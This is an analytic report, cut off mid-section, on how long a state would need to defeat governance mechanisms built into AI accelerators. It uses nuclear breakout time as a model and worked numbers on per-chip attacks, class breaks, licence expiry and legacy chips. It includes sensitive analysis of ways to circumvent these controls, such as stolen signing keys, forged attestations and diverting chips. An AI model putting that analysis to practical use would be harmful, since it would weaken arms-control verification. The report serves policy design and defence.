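# How long a state would need to defeat governance mechanisms in AI chips

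## Governed chips and breakout: the background

A hardware governance mechanism is a feature in or around a computer chip that reports on how the chip is used, or restricts that use. Researchers and some legislators want to fit such features to *accelerators*, the chips built to train and run AI models, of which Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. The features could help enforce export controls. A more ambitious use is to support an international agreement to limit AI. If rival states agreed not to train models beyond a certain size, the features could provide some of the evidence of compliance, and perhaps some of the enforcement.

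This report uses the shorter term *chip mechanism* for what the literature mostly calls a "hardware-enabled mechanism". A *governed chip* is an accelerator with a working chip mechanism, and a *legacy chip* is an accelerator made before anyone required one.

The difficulty is that the state the agreement restrains also owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings, and may have excellent laboratories.

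### Why agreements would act on accelerators

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual three reasons for an agreement to restrict computing power rather than data, algorithms or the work of researchers. Training runs need large sites that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips. Arithmetic operations can be counted, so negotiators can write numerical limits into a treaty.

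The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, performs perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ of these per second in a real training run. One H100 would need about 800 years to reach the EU threshold, and ten thousand would need about a month. Frontier training compute has been doubling roughly every six months, so the largest runs are now well above the threshold. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites reliably find data centres above that size, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

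Very few firms can make these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the bottlenecks in production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A rule that binds these companies reaches nearly every new accelerator but not the existing stock, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite as 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

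They also compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, four include kill-switches, and three include licences that the chip's low-level code would enforce. Their own preferred regime puts every chip in a monitored facility, with cutting the power as a last resort. That is sensible while inspectors are in the building. If the state expels them, it controls the power switch, and any mechanisms built into the chips are the only part of the agreement left on site.

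### Four kinds of chip mechanism

The proposals come down to four kinds of feature, often in combination:

- A licence lets a chip work only while it holds a current authorisation from its maker or a regulator. If nobody renews the authorisation, the chip stops.
- A usage limit caps something technical, such as the total computation in one training run or the number of chips that can work together.
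- A location check gives evidence of roughly where a chip is, for instance by timing its reply to a signal from a known landmark.
- A protected enclosure is a sealed housing around the chip and its memory. If it is *tamper-evident*, interference leaves marks that an inspector can find; if it is *tamper-responsive*, interference triggers the erasure of secrets or disables the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines all four in one design, called flexHEG. A small supervising processor sits next to the accelerator inside the enclosure, checks what the accelerator is doing, and can block it.

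None of this enforces an AI agreement today. Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that iPhones already use on-chip features to block unauthorised apps, and that leading AI chips contain much of the necessary technology. But manufacturers did not generally design that technology to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden it.

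American law may be the first to require governance mechanisms for chips, though for a narrower purpose. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to address smuggling. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, interprets the text that a House committee passed in March 2026 as counting periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so the act might not require any new feature in the chip. The toughest option is location signals from the chip itself. The trade association for American chipmakers called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December 2026, senators were still trying to add a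 group of chip-export measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

*Firmware* is the low-level code that runs a device's basic functions. An accelerator has several pieces of firmware, and new firmware can change what the chip will do, so a manufacturer might use it to add a licence requirement to chips it has already sold. The owner might want to change the firmware to remove that requirement. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two common protections. Secure Boot blocks any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection blocks old versions, so the owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw.

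Producing that signature takes a *signing key*, a secret number that the maker, or some authority under an agreement, uses to approve firmware or licences. The chip contains only a matching public number, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. So a state could take a chip apart, read out everything in it, and still not have the signing key. It would have to steal the key from whoever holds it, find a mistake in the code that checks signatures, or physically interfere with the check.

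Those options scale very differently. A stolen signing key, or a bug in the checking code, can be a *class break*, which opens every chip of that type with little extra work per chip. A *per-chip attack* needs physical work on each chip, so a state that wants ten thousand chips has to repeat the work ten thousand times. Petrie and colleagues allow for designs in which a quorum of states must approve a change of rules, so a single stolen key would not be enough.

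*Attestation* carries information the other way, from the chip to the outside. The chip produces a signed statement about its identity, its software or its state, and an inspector in another country can check the signature without a visit. Here the secret does sit inside the chip, in the hands of the very state under inspection. Anyone who extracts it can forge reassuring statements on an ordinary computer. In the flexHEG design the enclosure therefore erases this key when it detects an intrusion. (Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. An undeclared chip sends no statement, good or bad.)

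### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

The idea of measuring an agreement in months comes from nuclear arms control. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) defines "breakout" as the time a country would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb, conventionally 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. This excludes the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, which former US officials thought could take Iran about another year. Breakout time also doesn't measure intent, since every country has one, including those with no interest in a bomb.

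The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers made breakout time a design target. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the deal and 12 months or more once Iran had taken the first required steps. The deal gained this time through physical limits, with Iran removing two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad. The limits were meant to keep breakout time at one year or more for at least a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). That year would give other governments time to notice a breakout attempt and respond.

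However, the estimate covered only a breakout at Iran's *declared* facilities, while the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. An AI estimate that counted only declared, governed chips would similarly leave out secret ones. The buffer also lasted only as long as the limits did. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits the following year, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week".

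For AI, *breakout time* is the time from a state's decision to break an agreement until it has the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. One proposal for an AI pause, which appeared online in September 2026 ahead of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, copies the Iranian model. It would set limits so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself with no human help or enable biological attacks on people. Negotiators could adjust two main limits, the number of chips any one party may hold and the strength of the models it may start from, and could loosen one in exchange for tightening the other.

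The proposal's target is two to three years, compared with one year for Iran, mostly because nobody can estimate the AI figure well. AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms of enriched uranium used to measure nuclear breakout, and its progress speeds up along the way. A better AI model helps researchers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. The proposal argues that it is better to aim for three years and turn out to have one than to aim for one and turn out to have four months. That seems right as far as it goes, but the figure is a judgement call, as the proposal acknowledges.

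### Defeat time and warning time

Chip mechanisms affect only part of breakout time. *Defeat time* is the time a state needs to get usable, unrestricted computing from governed chips. Unlocking one chip in a laboratory is not enough, because a training run may need tens of thousands. Defeat time is more like the Iranian figure than AI breakout time is, because both cover only the time needed to get the key ingredient and exclude the work of turning it into the finished product.

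*Warning time* is the part of breakout time that remains after other parties can see that a breach has begun. Suppose a state decides on 1 January to break an agreement, and foreign intelligence services detect the breach on 1 March. The state's engineers have enough governed chips running without restrictions by 1 May, and the forbidden model is ready on 1 November. Defeat time is then four months, breakout time ten, and warning time eight. If the intelligence services detected the breach only in October, warning time would be about one month, even with the same chips and governance mechanisms.

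Warning time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a training pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, and calculates a "response window", the time a country has to act on a secret advance. This is close to warning time, but Gan derives it from how long the follower would take to catch up rather than from the date of detection. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 after two years, because both countries keep installing computers. In Gan's example, neither side would find the agreement worth its monitoring costs once the window fell below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, so the decimals mean little. The downward trend is more robust, at least for any agreement that stops training but lets the stock of chips grow.

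### Covert and overt defeat

A state can bypass a mechanism secretly or openly. Nuclear analysts have long made a similar distinction. In *Iran Ain’t Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, Acton (2015) described three ways Iran could cheat: renounce its commitments and expel the inspectors, use its declared sites to build a bomb and expect to be caught quickly, or build a secret parallel programme. He called the third "sneak-out" and considered it the most likely.

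*Covert defeat* of a chip mechanism is the analogue of sneak-out. For example, a state might stay in the agreement, disable the usage limit on some of its chips, train a forbidden model on them, and keep sending inspectors attestations that all its chips comply. It has to defeat the mechanism, fake the evidence, and leave no marks that a visiting inspector would find.

In *overt defeat*, a state does not hide its attempt to defeat the mechanisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions the option of building every new AI chip with a hardware lock that needs continuing approval from several parties. If a country withdrew, the others could stop approving and its chips would stop working. Its engineers could then work openly on defeating the locks. They could break seals without worrying about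 detection, and work on as many chips at once as the country had people and equipment for.

Covert and overt adversaries call for different defences. Petrie and Aarne want tamper evidence against covert adversaries, who fear discovery, and an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator against overt ones, who don't. A successful covert defeat may leave other parties almost no warning time. An overt attempt is visible, so the time they have left is mostly the time it takes to break the locks plus the time it takes to complete the training.

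When a state holds governed chips, has the laboratories, and has decided to break out, the delay from chip mechanisms depends partly on its access to other chips. It could use legacy chips or manufacture new ones with no mechanism in them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state with its own chip production could leave an agreement by making unrestricted chips again, but argues that this exit would be gradual enough for others to react. Legacy chips are less reassuring, because a lock that would hold for three years adds very little delay if the state has enough older accelerators to do the same job in one year.

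## How defeat time adds to breakout time

A lock on AI chips delays a breakout only by the unlocking work that remains when the state openly stops complying, and only if the state has no quicker source of computing. Suppose engineers need two years to learn how to unlock a governed chip and another three months to unlock a whole fleet, for a total defeat time of 27 months. If they spend the two years in secret, while their government still appears to comply, the lock delays the breakout by at most three months.

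### Five stages of defeat

To get from a locked fleet to a forbidden model, a state has to:

1. obtain sample chips to experiment on
2. find a flaw in the mechanism
3. turn the flaw into a method that works reliably
4. apply the method to the fleet
5. run the training

Defeat time covers the first four stages, and breakout time covers all five.

A state that has joined an agreement would have no trouble getting sample chips to attack, because it already owns thousands of governed chips and some of them will fail. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stoppages, according to Petrie and Aarne. The state could pass off a few working chips as failed ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes sending failed chips to a trusted facility for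 destruction, which would make this harder. It also proposes giving security researchers randomly chosen chips to attack, and a government could probably get some of its own people into that programme.

Finding a flaw takes skilled people and laboratories, but sometimes hardly any hardware. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes how two researchers in 2019 found a flaw in a hardware security module, a hardened computer that guards cryptographic keys, by testing the software emulator that came with its development kit. They then confirmed the flaw on a real module. A state that helps to design the mechanism could have a flaw ready before the first chip leaves the factory. Petrie and Aarne worry that such a state might steer the design of an enclosure so that a particular kind of laser attack works on it.

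A method that works one time in three in the laboratory is of little use against a fleet, so the engineers need to practise. They also need equipment and trained technicians. They can make all these preparations away from the fleet, using a modest number of chips. Petrie and Aarne think a covert state effort could involve hundreds of specialists. It is hard to keep that many people quiet, but intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories keep secrets that involve more people.

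Some methods are easier than others to apply to the fleet in secret. Software might spread through a data centre overnight and leave few traces. Physical work on each chip is much harder to hide, because inspectors need to find only one damaged enclosure. *International Security Applications* suggests testing a random one in 1,000 new chips before they go to customers, and calculates that this would have a 63% chance of exposing a batch with 1,000 compromised chips. By the same arithmetic, if inspectors in data centres examined one chip in 1,000 and always recognised tampering, a state that tampered with 100 chips would face a 10% chance of discovery, and one that tampered with 10,000 would be practically certain to be discovered.

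The training run then occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A state can hide the run only if it can also forge the evidence inspectors receive about those chips.

So a state that plans ahead can finish the first three stages before the breach, in which case those stages add nothing to warning time. If it did this work as a precaution, before deciding to break the agreement, they don't add to breakout time either. For an open breach that relies on physical attacks, warning time is the time the last two stages take, minus the time other states take to notice the breach.

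Other states can't use all of that time, so Gan's response window subtracts their delay in responding. If governments need two months to agree on a response, only two months out of four are useful. They may also have to unlock their own chips, and locks that are harder to break would delay them too. *International Security Applications* points out that when every country's chips enforce the same rules, a state that has secretly learned to disable the enforcement gets a head start while its rivals work out how to free their own chips. It therefore expects agreements that only verify behaviour to be more stable, on the whole, than agreements whose chips enforce the rules.

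### Three sources of computing

A state in breach can draw on legacy chips, on governed chips that it has unlocked, and on newly made chips with no mechanism in them. Write $L(t)$, $U(t)$ and $N(t)$ for the useful operations per second that these provide at time $t$ after the breach. The state's total rate of computing is

$$C(t) = L(t) + U(t) + N(t).$$

If the forbidden model needs $F$ operations of training, breakout comes at the time $T$ when the running total reaches $F$:

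$$\int_0^T C(t)\,dt = F.$$

Inspectors would do the same calculation in reverse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of what their chips have done and let outsiders check it. A data centre complies if it has too few unverified chip-hours for a violation, and a breakout happens when the state has accumulated enough of them.

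A state can use all three sources at the same time. Better locks reduce $U(t)$ but not $L(t)$ or $N(t)$. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide enforcement into stopping monitored chips from escaping control, tracking new chips, and finding hidden existing ones. They found that proposals for AI agreements concentrate on escape and give the other two problems less attention.

Adding the three terms assumes that chips of different ages, in different buildings, can work on one model. That looks increasingly reasonable. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one, and warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. If a state couldn't pool its chips, $T$ would be the shortest time that any one source would need on its own.

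$F$ is the hardest number to estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, but that limit is presumably well below what a dangerous model needs. $F$ also depends on how strong the state's models already are. *AI Breakout Time*, the pause proposal from September 2026, guesses that a limit of $N$ chips with GPT-6 as the strongest permitted model might give the same breakout time as $2N$ chips with the weaker Fable 5.0. $F$ falls as algorithms improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that training efficiency currently triples each year, and assumes that it would grow by a factor of 1.5 per year under an agreement that slows research.

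### Class breaks and per-chip attacks

How fast $U(t)$ rises depends mostly on whether the state has found a class break or has to work on each chip separately. The term "class break" comes from computer security. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of internet-connected video recorders and webcams, where a single flaw can let an attacker combine the devices into one huge network. Once one skilled person has worked out the attack, software can repeat it.

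Chip mechanisms could fail in the same way. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) considers a licensing scheme in which chips have no identity number, or have one that the owner can easily change. An attacker could then run thousands of chips on one licence. Logical flaws like this seem to be the more likely weakness in good hardware. *Tamper Resistance* reports that the known attacks on high-end security modules exploited logical flaws, not physical ones. This is a problem for chip mechanisms because a logical flaw can easily be a class break.

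Class breaks can also be hard to repair. A manufacturer can issue new firmware, but a state in open breach would not install it. A flaw in the silicon remains for the life of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws unless somebody makes a major effort, which might include replacing millions of insecure chips. It estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

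*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design meant to force attackers to work on each chip separately. It would scatter thousands of small security circuits across each accelerator, each of which blocks some essential function unless it has a recent licence. The main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker with physical tools would need to make thousands of precise edits to every chip without damaging the ordinary logic nearby. Attackers usually need to succeed only once, but a physical attack on this design would have to succeed against every circuit on every chip.

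A stolen signing key, or a mistake that all the circuits share, could still let a state defeat many chips at once. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different circuit designs in each chip and using a separate key for each batch. If 100,000 chips came in ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them.

A "per-chip" attack can also take less time than the number of chips suggests if one enclosure holds many of them. Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures around several accelerators or a whole rack, which would be easier to fit to existing hardware. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, so opening one enclosure of that size would give an attacker access to all 72.

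### A worked example

How much delay would a per-chip attack cause? Nobody has published measurements that settle this, so every input here is an assumption, chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The state has 100,000 governed chips, and each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second.
- The forbidden model needs $F = 3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 30 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.
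- The state has a reliable per-chip attack ready on the day of the breach. It takes four hours per chip at a specialised workstation.
- The state has 200 workstations, which run day and night and ruin no chips.
- It has no legacy chips and makes no new ones.

Together the chips perform $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations per second. Without locks, they would finish the training in 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. The workstations unlock 50 chips an hour, or 1,200 a day, so unlocking the whole fleet takes about 83 days.

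If each chip joins the training run as soon as technicians unlock it, the average chip misses only about half of the 83 days it takes to unlock them all. Training then finishes about 129 days after the breach (87 + 83/2), about 42 days later than it would without the lock.

If the state instead has a class break and needs three days to install the necessary software across the fleet, the run finishes on about day 88, one or two days later than it would without the lock. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, partly because the quickest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A state with a class break could start training on the day it gave notice and finish about a month before the notice period ended.

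Ansari argues that physical attacks by states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. But given the numbers above, I expect a determined state could attack that many chips.

The job would take 400,000 workstation-hours, or about 840 technicians working 40-hour weeks for 12 weeks. If a workstation cost $2 million (another assumption), 200 of them would cost $400 million. The chips would be worth $3 billion at $30,000 each, the price *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for an H100. Ansari's claim does not hold at four hours per chip, though it would if each chip took weeks.

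### Changing the inputs

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Assumed change | Days from breach to finished run |
|---|---|
| No locks | 87 |
| Class break, installed in three days | 88 |
| Per-chip attack, as in the example | 129 |
| One chip in five ruined during unlocking | 150 |
| Half of the chips ruined | 215 |
| 100 workstations | 170 |
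| 50 workstations | 241 |
| 10 workstations | 538 |
| Training cannot start until every chip is ready | 170 |
| One year of work after the breach to find a flaw and make the attack reliable | 494 |

Fewer workstations help the defender less than one might expect. With 50, the state would need 333 days to unlock the whole fleet, but it doesn't need the whole fleet. The first 72,000 chips finish the training on day 241. In general, let $D$ be the time the fleet would need without locks (87 days here) and $W$ the time to unlock all of it. Then

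$$T = D + \frac{W}{2} \ \text{ if } W \le 2D, \qquad T = \sqrt{2DW} \ \text{ if } W > 2D.$$

So at first, each extra day of unlocking adds half a day to breakout time. Once $W$ passes 174 days, breakout time grows with the square root of the work, so doubling it takes a lock that requires four times as much work. To hold this state off for two years, each chip would have to take about 150 hours to unlock instead of four.

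Petrie's scattered circuits might achieve that. If an attacker had to make 5,000 edits per chip at one minute each, each chip would take 83 hours. If 99.99% of edits succeeded, about 61% of chips would survive and the training would finish after about 705 days. At a 99.9% success rate, fewer than one chip in 100 would survive and the physical attack would be hopeless. Rack-sized enclosures have the opposite effect. If opening an enclosure of 72 chips took four hours of work, the 200 workstations would finish the fleet in 28 hours.

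Ruining a chip sets the state back more than a slow workstation does, because the chip never contributes anything rather than contributing late. But a state with spare chips can tolerate heavy losses. If it had 200,000 chips and ruined half, it would finish in 170 days, the same as if it had 100,000 chips, no losses and half as many workstations.

The state might also be unable to add chips to a run that is already under way. With 200 workstations, it would then wait 83 days, train for 87, and finish on day 170. With 50 workstations, it would finish on day 420 if it waited for every chip, but could finish on day 340 by starting on day 170 with about 51,000 chips.

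Hardware and algorithms also improve during a very slow run, so past a certain length, a developer gets a better model by starting later with better tools. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts this limit at about 4.5 months with today's growth in chip performance, algorithms and spending, and at 740 days with the slower growth it assumes under an agreement. Both figures are one divided by the sum of the continuous growth rates. The 241-day run with 50 workstations falls between the two, so it makes sense if the rest of the world keeps to the pause, but much less sense if the breach sets off a race.

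In the last row of the table, unlike in the other rows, the added time extends the breakout day for day, because the state has no working chips while it looks for a flaw. One year of searching adds more than three times as much delay as cutting the workstations from 200 to 50. This delay is also the easiest for a state to avoid, because it can search before the breach. A defender can count on the full 494 days only if the state did not start searching in advance.

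Two simplifications in the example probably make the locks look more effective than they are. It treats breakout as a single large training run, but the forbidden capability might come from a programme of research, where extra computing brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing, so a quarter of the chips gives half the speed. This would make the partly unlocked fleet more useful in the early weeks and cut the 129 days to about 115. The example also keeps $F$ fixed. If training efficiency tripled in a year, the same state with the same locks would break out in about 69 days.

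### How much one route can add

The example left out the other two sources of computing. Suppose the state also has legacy chips equivalent to 50,000 of the governed ones. This figure is also an assumption, and real stocks could be much larger or smaller. The legacy chips start work on the first day and would finish the training by themselves in 174 days, so even a perfect lock on the governed chips could not delay the breakout past day 174.

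| Assumed work to unlock each governed chip | Days to breakout, no legacy chips | Days to breakout, 50,000 legacy chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 58 |
| 4 hours | 129 | 86 |
| 40 hours | 380 | 148 |
| 400 hours | 1,203 | 170 |
| Impossible to unlock | never | 174 |

If the state can use the legacy chips, raising the work needed to defeat the lock from four hours to 40 adds 62 days to breakout time. Raising it to 400 hours adds about 22 more days, and making the lock impossible to defeat adds about another four.

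New chips set a similar but higher ceiling. Suppose a state has no legacy chips and nobody can break the locks. If its factories delivered nothing usable for a year and then the equivalent of 10,000 chips a month, each starting work on delivery, the state would finish the training about 593 days after the breach, so the "never" in the table would become about 20 months.

These ceilings affect what an agreement should prioritize. If the state has 50,000 legacy chips and the locks take 40 hours to defeat, perfect locks would delay its breakout by another 26 days. Removing the legacy chips and leaving the locks unchanged would delay it by about 230 days.

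## Licences, usage limits and location checks

The time a state needs to unlock a governed chip depends on what stops the chip from running. A licence can stop it directly. Usage counters and location checks mostly produce information, and a state that has openly left an agreement can ignore what other governments know about its chips. The counters and checks therefore delay an open breach only if a licence depends on them.

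### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) details what is probably the quickest design to deploy. It is a form of *offline licensing*, in which a chip needs a fresh digital permit from a regulator but no live internet connection. The mechanism is entirely firmware, which owners of existing chips would have to install. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of their warranties or future purchases.

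A licence is a small file that contains one chip's identity number, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The regulator signs the file with its secret key.

When the chip starts up, its firmware checks that:

- the licence is for this chip
- the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before
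- the allowance is a sensible number
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If all four checks succeed, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down while the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does no computing.

Petrie thought that engineers could build a rough version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that chips could be using it within a year. Nvidia's public documentation suggests the H100 already has the necessary security features, including Secure Boot and rollback protection.

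A state could defeat this design by breaking any one of its assumptions. The most important is that the chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The mechanism would also fail if the owner could rewrite the record of used licences, stop the meter from counting, or keep the chip running after the meter reached zero. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could achieve some of this, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles are a strong defence against a smuggler, but a weaker one against a state that can afford 200 workstations and several hundred technicians, like the one in the worked example above.

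### Time left on the licence

A state that leaves an agreement might not have to defeat the licensing mechanism straight away. Other governments can stop issuing licences, but the state's chips keep running until their current licences expire.

The worked example left this out. The table adds some licence time to the case with an 87-day training run and a four-hour attack on each chip. It assumes that the state starts unlocking chips on the day of the breach, while the rest of the fleet is used for training.

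| Licence time left on the day of the breach | Days from breach to finished run |
|---|---|
| None | 129 |
| 1 day | 128 |
| 1 week | 122 |
| 30 days | 104 |
| 90 days | 87 |

If the licences have 30 days left, the state unlocks 36,000 chips before the others stop, and the lock delays it by 17 days instead of 42. If they have 90 days left, the state finishes the training run before any licence expires and never has to defeat the lock. Even if nobody could break the lock, 30 days of licence time would let the state do about a third of the training.

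The chip's memory limits how short licences can be, because each one uses some of it up. To prevent reuse, the chip has to keep a permanent record of the licences it has used. The safest place Petrie identifies for this record is a bank of tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can easily restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If it had 20, used one per licence and worked for five years, each licence would have to last about three months, or about nine days if it had 200.

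Owners could also stockpile licences by requesting more than they use. Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. Another option in the same design avoids the memory problem by having the chip generate a request containing random data whenever it needs authorisation. The regulator signs that particular request, so a copy of an old authorisation would not work for the next request, which will contain different data.

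### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's later design, the off-switch from 2025 that scatters thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, puts this exchange into the silicon. Each block works independently:

1. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number for use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce only.
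3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with each operation that the block permits.
5. At zero, the block halts the piece of the chip's logic that it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A chip eventually stops if it receives no signal. The design doesn't use an "off" signal because a state could shield its chips from any signal and disconnect them from the internet.

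Nonces are 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie estimates a chance of about $10^{-25}$ that a new nonce would match an old licence, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all using two licences a day for five years.

The blocks are also small. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

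An attacker gains almost nothing by getting past one block. Each block controls something minor but necessary, such as an addition or the direction a data packet travels, and if even a few of these go wrong, the whole computation gives wrong results. The attacker therefore has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

Suppose an attacker's method of disrupting a security check works one time in 100. Getting past the single check in a firmware design would take about 100 attempts on average, while getting past 5,000 blocks one at a time would take about 500,000 attempts. Unless the changes were permanent, the attacker would also have to start again whenever the allowances ran out or the chip lost power.

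How much this helps the defender depends on where the blocks are. An accelerator contains more than a hundred nearly identical processing units. If each block controlled part of a single unit, a state that unlocked 70% of the units might be able to send all its work to those and use most of the chip. Putting blocks on the routes that all the units share would make this much harder. Petrie proposes an audit of each chip's layout to make sure every data path passes through several blocks.

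An intelligent attacker would look for something the blocks share, such as a mistake in a circuit that the designers copied 10,000 times, a random number generator that is less random than it should be, or the authoriser's signing key. A state might also have people inside the design team or the factory, so Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the plans.

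Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, and no laboratory has tried to break one. The argument for them rests on transistor counts from existing circuits and a list of possible attacks, each with a countermeasure. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars and no government backing, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as the "ambitious" case. Any defeat time for this design is therefore a guess, including the 83 hours per chip in the previous section.

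It would also need a reliable licensing service. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences a day would need two billion signatures daily, and a long interruption would stop the chips of owners who had done nothing wrong. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication by other means. By the table above, a week of licence time would shorten the breakout by only about seven days, which seems acceptable.

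### Usage limits

A limit on total computation requires a count of the chip's operations. The chip or a regulator compares the count with the limit, and the chip halts or reports a violation if the count exceeds it.

A regulator can learn little about a training run from one chip's count. Spread over 10,000 chips, the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in the draft treaty on superintelligence comes to $10^{20}$ operations per chip, or about three days' work for an H100. A chip that spent those three days answering customers' questions might report a similar number. To enforce the limit, a regulator would have to add up the counts from thousands of chips and know which of them were working on the same model.

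Petrie's licences avoid this problem by counting clock cycles, which measure only how long a chip has been in use. That makes them easier to build. Petrie compares them with Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to tell one kind of work from another. But a cycle count alone can't separate permitted work from forbidden work, so it only serves to switch chips on and off.

The count also has to be accurate. Accelerators already contain performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code runs slowly. Their readings are weak evidence against an owner because the owner's own software normally collects and reports them, so a state could report any number without touching the chip. Attestation would help if the chip signed the reading before the owner's software could change it. The state would then have to interfere with the meter itself, which Petrie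 considers difficult to prevent in general. The best available defence is to compare several meters, such as the different clocks inside a chip, and have the chip cancel its remaining allowance if they don't match. This works as long as the owner can't alter all the meters in the same way.

Another kind of usage limit caps how many chips can work together. For example, each chip could have a fixed list of partners with which it may exchange data at full speed. It would check the identity of each chip it connected to, and slow or close the connection if that chip was not on the list. This would hinder large training runs, in which thousands of chips have to share their results constantly.

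However, a cluster cap can fail without any attack on the hardware. It relies on training needing fast connections between chips, and that need shrinks whenever researchers find a way to train with less communication. If several sites with 5,000 chips each can train one model over ordinary networks, as Scher and Thiergart expect, a cap of 5,000 chips per cluster would do little to delay a breakout.

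### Measuring location by signal delay

In a delay-based location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip took. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark satisfies

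$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the true distance would probably be under 200 kilometres. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, and several landmarks narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

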